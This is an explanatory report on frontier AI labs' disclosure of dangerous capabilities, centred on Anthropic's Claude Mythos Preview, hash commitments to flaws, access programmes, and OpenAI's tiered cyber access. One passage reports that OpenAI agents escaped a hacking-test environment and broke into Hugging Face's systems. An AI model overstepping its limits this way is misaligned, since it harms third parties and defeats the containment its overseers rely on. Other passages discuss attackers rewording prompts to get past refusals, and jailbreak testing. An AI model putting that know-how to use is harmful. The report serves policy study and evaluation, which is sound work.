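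STREAM measures how well a lab reports a test, not whether the test was any good, so a lab could get full marks for a perfect description of a trivial test. Its first version also covers only benchmarks. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, Epoch AI counted the biology tests in the labs' model cards and found that benchmarks made up about 80% of Google DeepMind's, 50% of OpenAI's and 40% of Anthropic's. This version would therefore cover less than half of the biology tests Anthropic reported.

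Epoch AI also considers benchmarks the only tests whose reported results readers can clearly interpret, but models soon reach the top of the scale. Once a model beats every expert, as GPT-5.5 did on SecureBio's written tests, a higher score on the same test is weak evidence of additional danger. Labs then have to rely more on trials and practical tasks, which they report less clearly.

### Before and after safeguards

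A biology score also depends on whether the model's safeguards were on, since a refusal can look like inability. Readers can't tell from the report's title whether they were on. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that labs often use "model card" and "system card" for the same kind of document, although strictly a model card describes only the model and a system card also covers whatever surrounds it.

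Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that labs should report a model's test results both with and without safeguards. Results without safeguards estimate what an attacker could do after stealing the model or getting past its protections, while results with safeguards estimate what an ordinary user could get from it. The two results suggest different decisions.

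| | With safeguards, the model refuses dangerous requests | With safeguards, it often helps |
|---|---|---|
| **Without safeguards, no dangerous ability found** | Probably safe to sell as a service or release openly | May be safe for now, but needs better safeguards before a stronger model |
| **Without safeguards, dangerous ability found** | May be safe as a restricted service, but not as an open-weight model | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

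A lab can report whether its model refuses dangerous requests and what the model could do if it didn't refuse. Reporting only one of these results hides differences in the other. If a lab says only that its model refuses, for example, readers can't tell whether theft of the model would cause minor harm or a disaster.

Bowen and colleagues reviewed the practice of several developers and found that few reported results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI reported both for its o1 model, with scores and methods. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models but didn't say how rarely it refused, and it gave no results with safeguards on. Google reported tests of Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards, even though customers could easily remove them from some versions by retraining. Meta gave one vague sentence about Llama 3.1 and weapons, and DeepSeek's model card for V3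 reported no safety tests. Outside testers mostly worked with versions that had safeguards, possibly because the labs gave them no others. All of these models are now obsolete, so the review is better evidence of why the standard of reporting both was needed than of what labs do today.

One way to produce the second result is to give the protected model the same capability tests again. OpenAI later came to reject this method, calling it a "flawed approach" in its 2025 framework and promising to examine each safeguard separately.

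Suppose a model answers 80% of dangerous questions without safeguards and 5% with them, which suggests that the safeguards remove nearly all the danger. If a skilled attacker can reword the questions and get answers to 70%, the 5% mainly shows that the model refuses people who ask plainly. Bowen and colleagues partly accept this point, since they treat results with safeguards as a minimum estimate of the harm an attacker could cause. The two positions are compatible if the result with safeguards comes from people trying hard to break them, and the lab reports how much effort they needed.

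The second result became more important during 2025. As *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* recounts, the labs had defended their releases by arguing that their models lacked dangerous biological abilities, until Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI began to say that their most powerful models might have them. After that, the case for releasing such a model depended on filters and on preventing its theft, so a report that covered only capabilities would leave out most of the argument for safety.

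### How well do system cards meet these standards?

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, a standard all three researchers had helped write. The reports were OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers chose some of the most detailed reports available, so their comparison is useful for finding gaps in good reports but can't show what a typical one contains.

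*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) used an automated system to score the documentation of 50 models against 23 items in eight sections, based partly on EU requirements. Safety tests and critical risks made up 45% of the marks. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. Providers lost the most marks for missing information on deception, false statements and child safety. Scoring all 50 models cost less than $3, so anyone could repeat the exercise with each new release. Automated scoring detects missing sections well but is probably worse at detecting uninformative ones.

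The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, uses human reviewers to grade companies on safety more generally. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because it ran a wider range of tests and used a variety of outside testers. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades overall. xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh place since the previous edition, so its practices may have worsened after Mamirov and colleagues scored its documents. But the two assessments also measured different things, and a company can fill in most sections of a card without doing much about the risks it describes.

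The institute's earlier *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) includes details that a single percentage for transparency would hide. Anthropic ran its final biology tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the version it released. However, it did not test for chemical risks, even though its policy has thresholds for both chemical and biological weapons.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies on what they promised to share about test results, not on what they published. Anthropic received 77%, OpenAI and Microsoft 64% each, Google DeepMind 43%, and the lowest-scoring company 0%. The scores need redoing because they predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its framework and the latest version of Google's, though the clause for which Google lost marks is much the same.

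#### The late and missing reports of 2025

In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro but didn't publish its model card until weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Both decisions drew criticism, which suggests that people already expected a report at release.

Both companies have since published documentation for newer models. Google had documented Gemini 3 by the time of Mamirov and colleagues' December 2025 study. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) covers two models, Astra and Sol. It has separate sections for tests of High and Critical biological ability, a section on how OpenAI uses the models internally, and a log of later changes.

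The written promises have improved less than the practice. OpenAI's framework still limits publication to "major deployments" without defining the term, so the company could repeat the argument it made about GPT-4.1 for another model. Google's section on disclosures still doesn't commit to a public report or a date for one. If either company released a model without a card, critics could more easily cite its past conduct than a broken promise, except where a law now requires a report.

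### Why do labs leave things out?

A lab that withholds details about a biology test usually says it wants to prevent misuse. This is a good reason to leave out an attack scenario or the wording that defeats a filter, but a poor one to leave out the number of questions, the margin of error or the qualifications of the human experts. McCaslin and colleagues found that reports frequently omit basic details of method, and concern about misuse can't explain most of those gaps.

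Labs might leave out some details because they are rushed. If so, they could add them with little effort using the three-page template that comes with STREAM. A lab that still left out the same details after having the template for months would probably have another reason.

Protecting trade secrets is a more plausible reason for withholding training data or elicitation methods, because rivals could copy them. A lab with this worry should be willing to show the material to a government institute under a confidentiality agreement. A refusal would suggest that the lab was avoiding scrutiny, although it might instead distrust the institute's security. Anthropic marks each redaction, which could provide better evidence of a lab's motives if each mark clearly gave the reason. Outsiders could then count how many redactions concerned public safety and how many concerned business, and reviewers could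 check whether the stated reasons were honest.

A company that wanted to avoid regulation would have reason to publish reassuring results and withhold alarming ones. McCaslin and colleagues point to the drug company Merck, which for years obscured evidence that its painkiller Vioxx endangered patients' hearts. If an employee or a court released an AI lab's internal results, outsiders could detect similar concealment by comparing them with the published ones. Labs could also register their planned tests and thresholds in advance, which would make a missing result obvious.

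In its announcement about Astra, OpenAI told officials and the public that the model was more dangerous than any it had released, and committed to stronger safeguards. That is hard to explain as an attempt to avoid regulation. But the announcement was also good publicity, because a claim that a model can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems will interest potential buyers, such as security firms, as much as regulators.

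The pause in August makes pure advertising a less likely explanation, because delay costs money and gives rivals time to catch up. But a few weeks' delay could still be worth it for that much attention. Stronger evidence against advertising would be a lab giving the same prominence to dangerous abilities in models it didn't plan to sell, or publishing results in which its model did worse than expected. If a lab repeatedly announced dangers that outside testers couldn't find, advertising would become the better explanation.

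That last test requires outsiders who can publish what they find. In December 2025, none of the 12 companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* promised to let outside testers write their reports independently and without suppression. Anthropic has since committed not to restrict what the formal reviewers of its Risk Reports can publish, including criticism of the company's conduct, except for confidential information. That commitment doesn't cover the testers it hires to examine a model before release, who are usually the first outsiders to see a dangerous result.

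## What did Anthropic disclose and withhold about Claude Mythos Preview?

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and that it did not plan to release the model to the public. It published a system card of about 245 pages, described a few flaws that software makers had already fixed, and withheld the details of the rest. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 12 launch partners, including Anthropic itself, that would use the model to look for flaws in their own software and in open-source code. More than 40 other organisations also got access.

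Anthropic told the public about a dangerous capability but withheld the model and most of what it had found. Critics disagreed about whether it had published enough for anyone to check its claims, and whether it was keeping the model from the right people.

### The decision to withhold the model

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), signs of unusual ability during training worried the company enough that, for the first time, it tested a model's behaviour for 24 hours before allowing wide internal use. Staff then found that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws without human help, and Anthropic decided to give it only to a small number of partners.

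*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes the model's hacking ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. Anthropic had not trained it specifically to hack. Other labs were pursuing the same improvements, so Anthropic expected similar models to follow soon.

Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that a misconfigured publishing system exposed a draft blog post about the model roughly two weeks before the launch. By April, Anthropic could no longer keep the model's existence secret, so its announcement is slightly weaker evidence that it was willing to disclose. But some partners had already been using the model for several weeks, so Anthropic had probably planned to announce it anyway. Anthropic also told Platformer that it had briefed senior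 US officials before the launch, including some at CISA and CAISI.

Anthropic's safety framework did not require it to withhold the model. Anthropic says so in a footnote to the system card, and the card rates the catastrophic risks that the framework covers as low. The framework has no threshold for hacking, so it would not require Anthropic to withhold its next model on those grounds either.

### What Anthropic made public

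The four levels of detail in the water-utility example fit this case fairly well.

| Level of detail | What Anthropic published | What it kept back |
|---|---|---|
| That the capability exists | The model can find and exploit unknown flaws in all major operating systems and browsers | Little |
| How strong it is | Scores beside those of older models; outside testers' successes and failures | An exact count of the flaws |
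| How Anthropic measured it | An outline of the search procedure and some of its costs | The names of the outside testers who ran the hacking tests |
| The method or output itself | Full accounts of some patched flaws | Details of the unpatched flaws, which were over 99% of the total, and the model |

The most striking score came from a test on an old version of Firefox, in which Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had managed two in several hundred attempts. The system card adds that nearly all of Mythos Preview's successful attempts used the same two flaws, and that the test left out some of the browser's defences. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Across both versions of the test, it could exploit four distinct flaws, compared with one for Opus 4.6.

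The card reports failures as well as successes. In outside tests, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours. But it could not complete one on an industrial network, and it found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running software. Anthropic would have had little reason to publish these failures if it only wanted to alarm readers.

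Anthropic chose three patched flaws as its main examples. The first, a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, let attackers crash machines remotely. The second was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. The third was a chain of flaws in Linux that could give an ordinary user complete control of a machine. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the FFmpeg flaw was not critical and would be hard to exploit, but the main announcement does not mention this.

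Describing patched flaws still carried some risk, because some users install patches late, but Anthropic apparently thought it needed to give outsiders some evidence they could inspect.

### How a hash proves that a lab already had a finding

Anthropic couldn't show the unpatched flaws to people who doubted its claims, and Carlini and colleagues concede that this made some of those claims difficult to verify. As a partial solution, they published 15 hashes of documents about flaws in browsers, operating systems, cryptographic software and other products.

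Like the entries in Anthropic's ledger, each hash is a short string computed from a file. Anthropic used a version of the public standard SHA-3 whose output is always 224 bits, written as 56 characters. Suppose a lab finds a flaw on 1 March and wants to be able to prove this later:

1. The lab writes a report on the flaw, *d*.
2. It computes the report's hash, *h* = *H*(*d*). Changing a single comma in the report would produce a completely different hash.
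3. It publishes *h* that day and sends *d* privately to the software's maker.
4. The maker releases a patch in May, and the lab then publishes *d*.
5. Anyone can now compute *H*(*d*) and check that it matches the string from March.

Nobody can feasibly work backwards from *h* to *d*. The lab also can't feasibly write two different reports with the same hash, so it can't later substitute a flaw it found in April. Finding two such reports would take about 2^112 (5 × 10^33) attempts, or roughly 160 trillion years for a computer making a trillion attempts a second.

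The flaw stays secret only if the report is hard to guess. If the report contained only a project, a file, a line number and a type of flaw, an attacker could hash every plausible combination and look for a match. Trying a hundred billion combinations at a million a second would take just over a day. A long report written in the lab's own words avoids this problem, as does adding a random string before hashing.

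#### What a hash cannot prove

A hash proves almost nothing about a document's contents until the lab publishes the document. Carlini and colleagues point out that the files behind their hashes could be empty. Publication shows that the lab had the text by the date it posted the hash, but someone still has to test whether the flaw was real. Even if it was, a human researcher rather than the model might have found it.

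A lab that posts a hash on its own website could edit the page later, so sceptics need an independent copy, made when the hash was posted, to confirm the date.

A lab could also publish a hundred hashes, many of them for doubtful findings, and reveal only the documents for the 15 findings that turned out well. Anthropic addressed this by promising to publish every document behind the hashes in its April post, no later than 135 days after reporting each flaw to the affected party. Outsiders don't know when Anthropic made those reports, so they can't tell when each document is due. The promise is worth checking because Anthropic later admitted leaving some other serious flaws unpublished past its usual deadline.

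Fifteen hashes also can't support a claim to have found thousands of flaws. Anthropic's later public ledger, which has thousands of hashed entries, comes much closer to supporting it.

### Who got the model, and whom they could tell

Besides Anthropic, the launch partners were the cloud companies Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services; the chip and device makers NVIDIA, Apple and Broadcom; the network and security firms Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and Cisco; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. Anthropic did not name the 40 or more other organisations. It offered participants up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

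Participants could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic monitored their use for signs of abuse but did not block suspicious requests, because defenders often need to build an attack to show that a flaw is serious. Preventing misuse therefore depended heavily on choosing trustworthy participants.

The original terms also included a confidentiality agreement. In a letter reproduced in *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026), Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic US representative, objected that the agreement stopped participants from sharing serious flaws with other organisations. A large hospital that found a weakness, for example, couldn't warn smaller hospitals that used similar software. Gottheimer also complained that the programme left out many vulnerable organisations of all sizes.

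By 18 May, Anthropic had loosened the terms. Its spokesperson told the Wall Street Journal that partners had asked for confidentiality at the outset, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Loosening the Secrecy Around Claude Mythos*. That is plausible, since few companies want others to publicise flaws in their products. But a partner's wish to keep flaws in its own products private doesn't justify stopping it from warning other users of the same software.

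The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that partners could now share findings with other companies' security teams, regulators, open-source maintainers, the press and the public, if they followed the usual rules of responsible disclosure. Anthropic could have allowed most of this sharing from the start without giving anyone else the model.

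Access widened over the following months, apart from an interruption in June, when US export controls forced newer Anthropic models offline.

| Date in 2026 | Who gained access | What they could use |
|---|---|---|
| By 7 April | 12 launch partners and over 40 other organisations | Mythos Preview itself, for defensive work |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries | The same |
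| 21 August | Business customers of Anthropic's code-scanning product | Results from the newer Mythos 5, without direct access to the model |
| 6 October | Security professionals who qualify for one of three access tiers | Mythos 5.1 and other models, with fewer blocks on security work |

The June group included organisations in power, water, health care and communications, according to Tarre's (2026) *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organisations*. These organisations are closer to the defenders Gottheimer had in mind than the technology companies at the launch were. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* lists countries friendly to the United States, including Canada, France, India and Japan.

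The August change gave customers the model's results without letting them instruct the model directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from letting people give the model their own instructions. Customers of the scanning product instead submit code they own and receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes, so they can't ask the model to write an attack. Someone could still submit stolen code, or misuse a description of a flaw in software that others also run, but the scanning product is much safer than unrestricted access and reaches far more defenders.

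### Was the warning marketing?

Platformer noted at the launch that critics often see labs' ominous statements about their own models as a strange form of marketing. OpenAI faced similar suspicion in 2019, when it released its language model GPT-2 in stages. The software developer Simon Willison acknowledged in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026) that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz". But he also found OpenBSD's published fix, traced the surrounding code back 27 years, and concluded that Anthropic's caution was probably warranted.

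The UK AI Security Institute's own test results, published on 13 April, are stronger evidence than one old flaw, which shows only that Anthropic had found something real. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites the institute's findings that Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises and completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic, the institute had found by 22 May that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks. The 32-step test had no active defenders, so these results don't show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

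Two new academic tests also helped to answer the complaint that Anthropic had picked its most impressive examples. Their designers chose the flaws, which makes it harder for a lab to show only its successes. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, report the results:

- **ExploitGym** contains 898 fixed flaws. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. The basic version of the test switches off some security protections.
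- **ExploitBench** uses 41 fixed flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Mythos Preview gained full control of that component in 21 cases, and no other model did so under the same conditions.

Anthropic ran the Mythos tests itself, though ExploitBench's designers checked their results. Researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google contributed to ExploitGym. So the evidence is not fully independent, but it agrees with the institute's.

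These results make it very unlikely that Anthropic invented the danger, though it may still have welcomed the publicity. They also suggest that Anthropic's lead was narrow. Mosk cites a score of 120 on ExploitGym for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out 16 days after the Mythos announcement.

### How many of the flaws were real?

flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* objected that the system card's section on hacking gave no count of unknown flaws, no breakdown by severity and no false-positive rate, the share of reported flaws that turn out not to be flaws. The claim of "thousands" appeared only in the announcement and the technical post. This was a fair criticism. A model that raises ten false alarms for every real flaw is much less useful to a defender, and somewhat less frightening, than one that is nearly always right.

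The technical post had instead reported that human reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports and were within one level in 98%. But Anthropic had checked and filtered the findings before sending them to these reviewers, and agreement on severity does not measure the false-positive rate.

On 22 May, Anthropic published figures for its scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 of its findings high or critical in severity, and reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had assessed 1,752 of these.

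| Result of the review | Findings | Share of those assessed |
|---|---|---|
| Real flaws | 1,587 | 90.6% |
| Real flaws of high or critical severity | 1,094 | 62.4% |
| Not valid | 165 | 9.4% |

A false-positive rate of 9.4% is low for this kind of work and shows that most of the findings were real. The severity ratings were less accurate. Only about 69% of the real flaws (1,094 of 1,587) deserved a high or critical rating, so the 89% agreement in April seems optimistic as a guide to the rest. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the April sample may have included less severe flaws.

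Anthropic then applied the 62.4% to all 6,202 findings and estimated that nearly 3,900 would prove to be serious. This estimate is reasonable only if the findings reviewers had already checked resembled the rest, and Anthropic didn't explain how it chose which findings to have checked.

Some partners have published their own figures. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and considered the model's false-positive rate better than that of human testers. Companies that volunteer such figures may have had better results than the rest, though anyone can inspect the software that Mozilla fixed.

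### A private stock of unfixed flaws

Kelsey Piper, quoted in Platformer, raised the separate concern that a private company now held powerful attacks on almost every well-known software project. Platformer added that the model had become a more attractive target for thieves. Better test results can't resolve Piper's concern, because a stronger model makes its owner's position more worrying.

The stock of unpatched software flaws that Anthropic holds shrinks whenever a maker patches one, but Anthropic finds flaws faster than it can report them, so it has a backlog of unreported ones. Limiting access to Claude Mythos Preview does not protect that backlog from theft.

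Anthropic's defence is that somebody else would soon have such a model. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, called Glasswing "really necessary" and predicted in April that in about six months open-weight models would match the leading ones at finding bugs. They were slower to catch up at exploiting bugs, which is harder. In a US government assessment from July that Mosk cites, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 on ExploitBench, compared with 57.2 for Mythos Preview. This lag gave defenders more time, provided that nobody stole Mythos Preview.

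### Did early access help defenders?

Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, tried to measure what the selected companies gained. The study covers 177,104 flaws published between January 2024 and October 2026. Nearly all have a CVE number, the standard identifier for a publicly disclosed flaw, and the other 720 come from China's national database. Mosk compares 13 companies and organisations that had access (the 12 launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's terms barred from its models.

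The study uses a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose that monthly disclosures rise from 30 to 90 at firms with access and from two to three at firms without it. Disclosures have tripled at the firms with access, but grew by half at the others, so the relative increase is 3 ÷ 1.5 = 2, a doubling. In simplified form, Mosk estimates:

log(1 + *N*) = *a* + *m* + *β* × access

Here *N* is the number of flaws that affect a firm's products and became public in a given month, *a* is the firm's usual level, and *m* captures changes that affect all firms that month. "Access" is one if the firm has the model and zero otherwise, so *β* measures the extra change that comes with access. Mosk's main estimate of *β* is 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.19, disclosures more than doubled relative to the Chinese firms. That is about 36 extra disclosures a month for each firm, on top of an earlier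 average of 29.

The size of the effect depends on the comparison.

| Firms without access | Period | Relative increase in disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| 267 Chinese firms | October 2025 to September 2026 | About 120% |
| The 27 Chinese technology firms that Mosk lists by name | The same | About 90% |
| Chinese firms and nine Russian firms | The same | About 120% |
| 26 large firms from other countries | October 2025 to May 2026 | About 40% |

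Adding the Russian firms makes almost no difference because they had only ten published flaws in the period. The 26 large firms are probably more like the Glasswing partners, and comparing the partners with them gives a much smaller and less certain effect. This comparison covers only the first two months after the launch, because some of the large firms may have gained access in June. The partners' disclosures continued to rise after that, so 40% may understate the full effect. Mosk also repeated the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier and found no increase.

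The extra disclosures were not mainly trivial, since those of high-impact flaws rose to about two and a half times their earlier level relative to the Chinese firms. Disclosures of flaws that the companies' own staff had found rose from about four a month to 32, which is good evidence that the companies were using the model to find new problems rather than clearing old ones.

#### What outside researchers did

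Many independent researchers earn money by finding flaws in large companies' software, but those outside the partner firms could not use Mythos Preview. Mosk followed 7,237 researchers who received credit for a flaw in 2024. After the launch, a researcher who had previously worked only on the partners' software reported 57% fewer flaws in that software than one who had never worked on it, and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' software. Researchers did not become more likely to stop reporting flaws altogether.

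This might spread some of the benefit to companies without access, because experienced researchers started checking their code instead. But the fall is small, about one flaw every two years for the researchers who had concentrated on partners' software, and part of it may continue an earlier trend. Total outside reports to the partner firms tripled, mostly because of people who had received no credits in 2024. The study therefore shows that established researchers moved elsewhere, but not that partners lost outside help overall.

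#### Did attackers use the extra flaws?

The share of partners' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms, about two thirds of its pre-launch level of 1.4%. The number of exploited flaws did not change, so the drop does not by itself show a large gain in security.

Rough arithmetic from Mosk's averages shows how both can be true. Before the launch, the 13 firms together disclosed about 380 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of them (1.7%) within three months. If the firms disclose 845 a month and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share falls to 0.8% even though nobody has prevented an attack. The result is still somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that publishing hundreds of extra flaws gave attackers few new opportunities.

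Mosk calls the fall in the exploited share "suggestive rather than established". The main comparison includes only eight exploited flaws at the Chinese firms. Researchers also tend to detect attacks on Chinese products much later, a median of 175 days after publication, so a one-month window misses most of them. The counts can rule out a doubling of attacks on the partners, but not a moderate rise or fall. If the model is helping defenders find flaws before attackers do, the benefit may take longer to appear, because attackers had probably developed many of this year's attacks before April.

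#### What the study cannot settle

Anthropic chose partners that were among the world's largest software makers, with big security teams and enough money to act on what the model found. They also received free use of it. A small hospital with the same access might have gained much less. Joining a well-publicised security programme may also have encouraged the partners to look harder for flaws, even without Mythos Preview.

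The study also counts disclosures rather than flaws, so a company that finds 1,000 flaws and publishes 50 looks the same as one that finds only 50 and publishes them all. Anthropic's partners reported finding more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms. The finding that companies fixed reported flaws as quickly as before is also limited, because it covers only flaws that they had fixed and disclosed. Mosk doesn't observe whether users installed the patches.

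Mosk compares firms that had Mythos Preview with firms that did not, while Anthropic was withholding it from the public. The results therefore support giving defenders early access, but they can't show how many attacks the limited release prevented. That would require knowing what attackers would have done if Anthropic had sold the model to everyone in April.

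## Did other developers adopt the same practice?

Other developers adopted part of Anthropic's practice. During 2026, OpenAI and the Chinese lab Z.ai also announced that their models had become dangerously good at hacking, and both limited some access for a while. But neither kept a new flagship model from the public for months, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI sold its main models to everyone but restricted what unverified users could do with them. Z.ai delayed the release of one model's weights by two weeks, then let anyone download them.

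### The first attempt, in 2019

Seven years earlier, OpenAI had tried to set a norm of holding models back. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write convincing fake news, and declined to release the full version. Some researchers thought this a wise precaution and others a publicity stunt, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. In May OpenAI began a "staged release" of larger and larger versions, and it published the full model in November.

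OpenAI said it hoped others would do the same. Jack Clark, its policy director, told the US Congress in June 2019 that staged release was a prototype for responsible norms. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, doubted that the delay did much good in this case, because others could easily replicate the work, but thought it might set a useful precedent.

Huyen was right about replication. That summer Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had built a copy of GPT-2, then decided not to release it after talking to OpenAI. In August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published their own version with 1.5 billion parameters. Leahy had accepted the norm, but his restraint made little difference once others ignored it. The harms OpenAI feared had not appeared by the time it released the full model, and according to The Decoder, the existence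 of alternatives probably contributed to the decision to release it.

AI developers continued to test their models but stopped withholding them. They came to examine a model before launch, train it to refuse harmful requests, publish a system card and then release it. OpenAI offered GPT-3 as an online service and ChatGPT as a public product, while Meta let people download its LLaMA models. Testing probably survived because a company could test a model and still sell it. The earlier withholding was also based on a guess about what people might do with fake news, whereas Anthropic in 2026 could point to flaws that its model had found.

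### OpenAI restricted users rather than the model

OpenAI had started to limit who could get hacking help from its models before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) described a pilot scheme to accompany GPT-5.3-Codex, its best model for hacking at the time. The model's training and filters blocked requests that looked malicious. Security professionals who verified their identity would get fewer refusals, and an invited group could apply for more permissive models. OpenAI expected many developers to offer models with similar hacking abilities soon, some of them open-weight, and wanted defenders to benefit first.

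On 14 April, a week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI said it was expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refused fewer requests, for users who passed the strictest checks. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that no one should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The post doesn't name Anthropic, but this position contrasts with Anthropic's recent decision to pick about 50 organisations to receive its model.

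That month The Decoder expected OpenAI's next major model to show whether Anthropic's restraint was a norm or an exception. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the general public on 23 April. Its ExploitGym score showed that it was not much weaker than Mythos Preview. AISI, the UK institute that tests models, says the two showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore had models of roughly similar strength, but only Anthropic withheld its model from the general public.

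OpenAI relied on refusals instead. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates three levels of access with a request for code that exploits a known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses or offers a harmless alternative, such as a program that checks for the vulnerable version. With trusted access, the same model writes the exploit but won't run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber will also run it against a live website, for users who have passed further checks and have permission to attack the site.

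OpenAI intended GPT-5.5-Cyber to refuse fewer requests than GPT-5.5, but not to be much more capable. GPT-5.5, which was on general sale, therefore already had the dangerous ability, and anyone who could get past its refusals could use it. Anthropic avoided that risk in April by restricting access to its own model, but this also left most defenders without it.

In May OpenAI launched Daybreak, a wider security programme built on trusted access. Any defender could ask to join, which made it more open than Project Glasswing, but The Next Web (2026) reports that organisations still had to request a scan or talk to OpenAI's sales staff. In August OpenAI split access into two tiers, Blue for most defenders and Red for specialists who build and test attacks.

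OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a large difference between the tiers in an internal test of requests for advanced attack work. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of the requests for ordinary users and 2% for Blue users. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which was available only to Red users, completed 95%. OpenAI had also trained this model to be better at some hacking tasks, so the other tiers were denied its added skill as well as its greater willingness to help.

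OpenAI launched GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model built specifically to help with attacks, without the system card that people had come to expect at release. It promised to publish the card later. OpenAI did disclose the model's ability in the announcement, which included test results and a risk rating of High, below Critical.

#### Astra

OpenAI didn't withhold Astra either, although it rated the model Critical on 1 September. It released Astra two days later, and its *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model OpenAI had ever broadly deployed. A small group of testers got Astra's most advanced hacking abilities first, and approved defenders were to get them next through Daybreak Blue.

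Everyone else got a model with stronger safeguards. In tests with jailbreaks, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a substantial improvement, but it would still leave about one in twelve requests for the other filters to catch, and a determined attacker can try repeatedly.

Astra's delay had a second cause. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Astra wasn't involved, but OpenAI paused some training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks while it secured its own infrastructure. Because some of the delay was a response to this accident, not all of it is evidence that OpenAI will hold back a model because of what customers might do with it.

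### Z.ai went from no delay to two weeks

Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that security researchers worried the release made advanced hacking much cheaper. But CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged the model's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. So Z.ai had not yet released anything with the abilities that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview.

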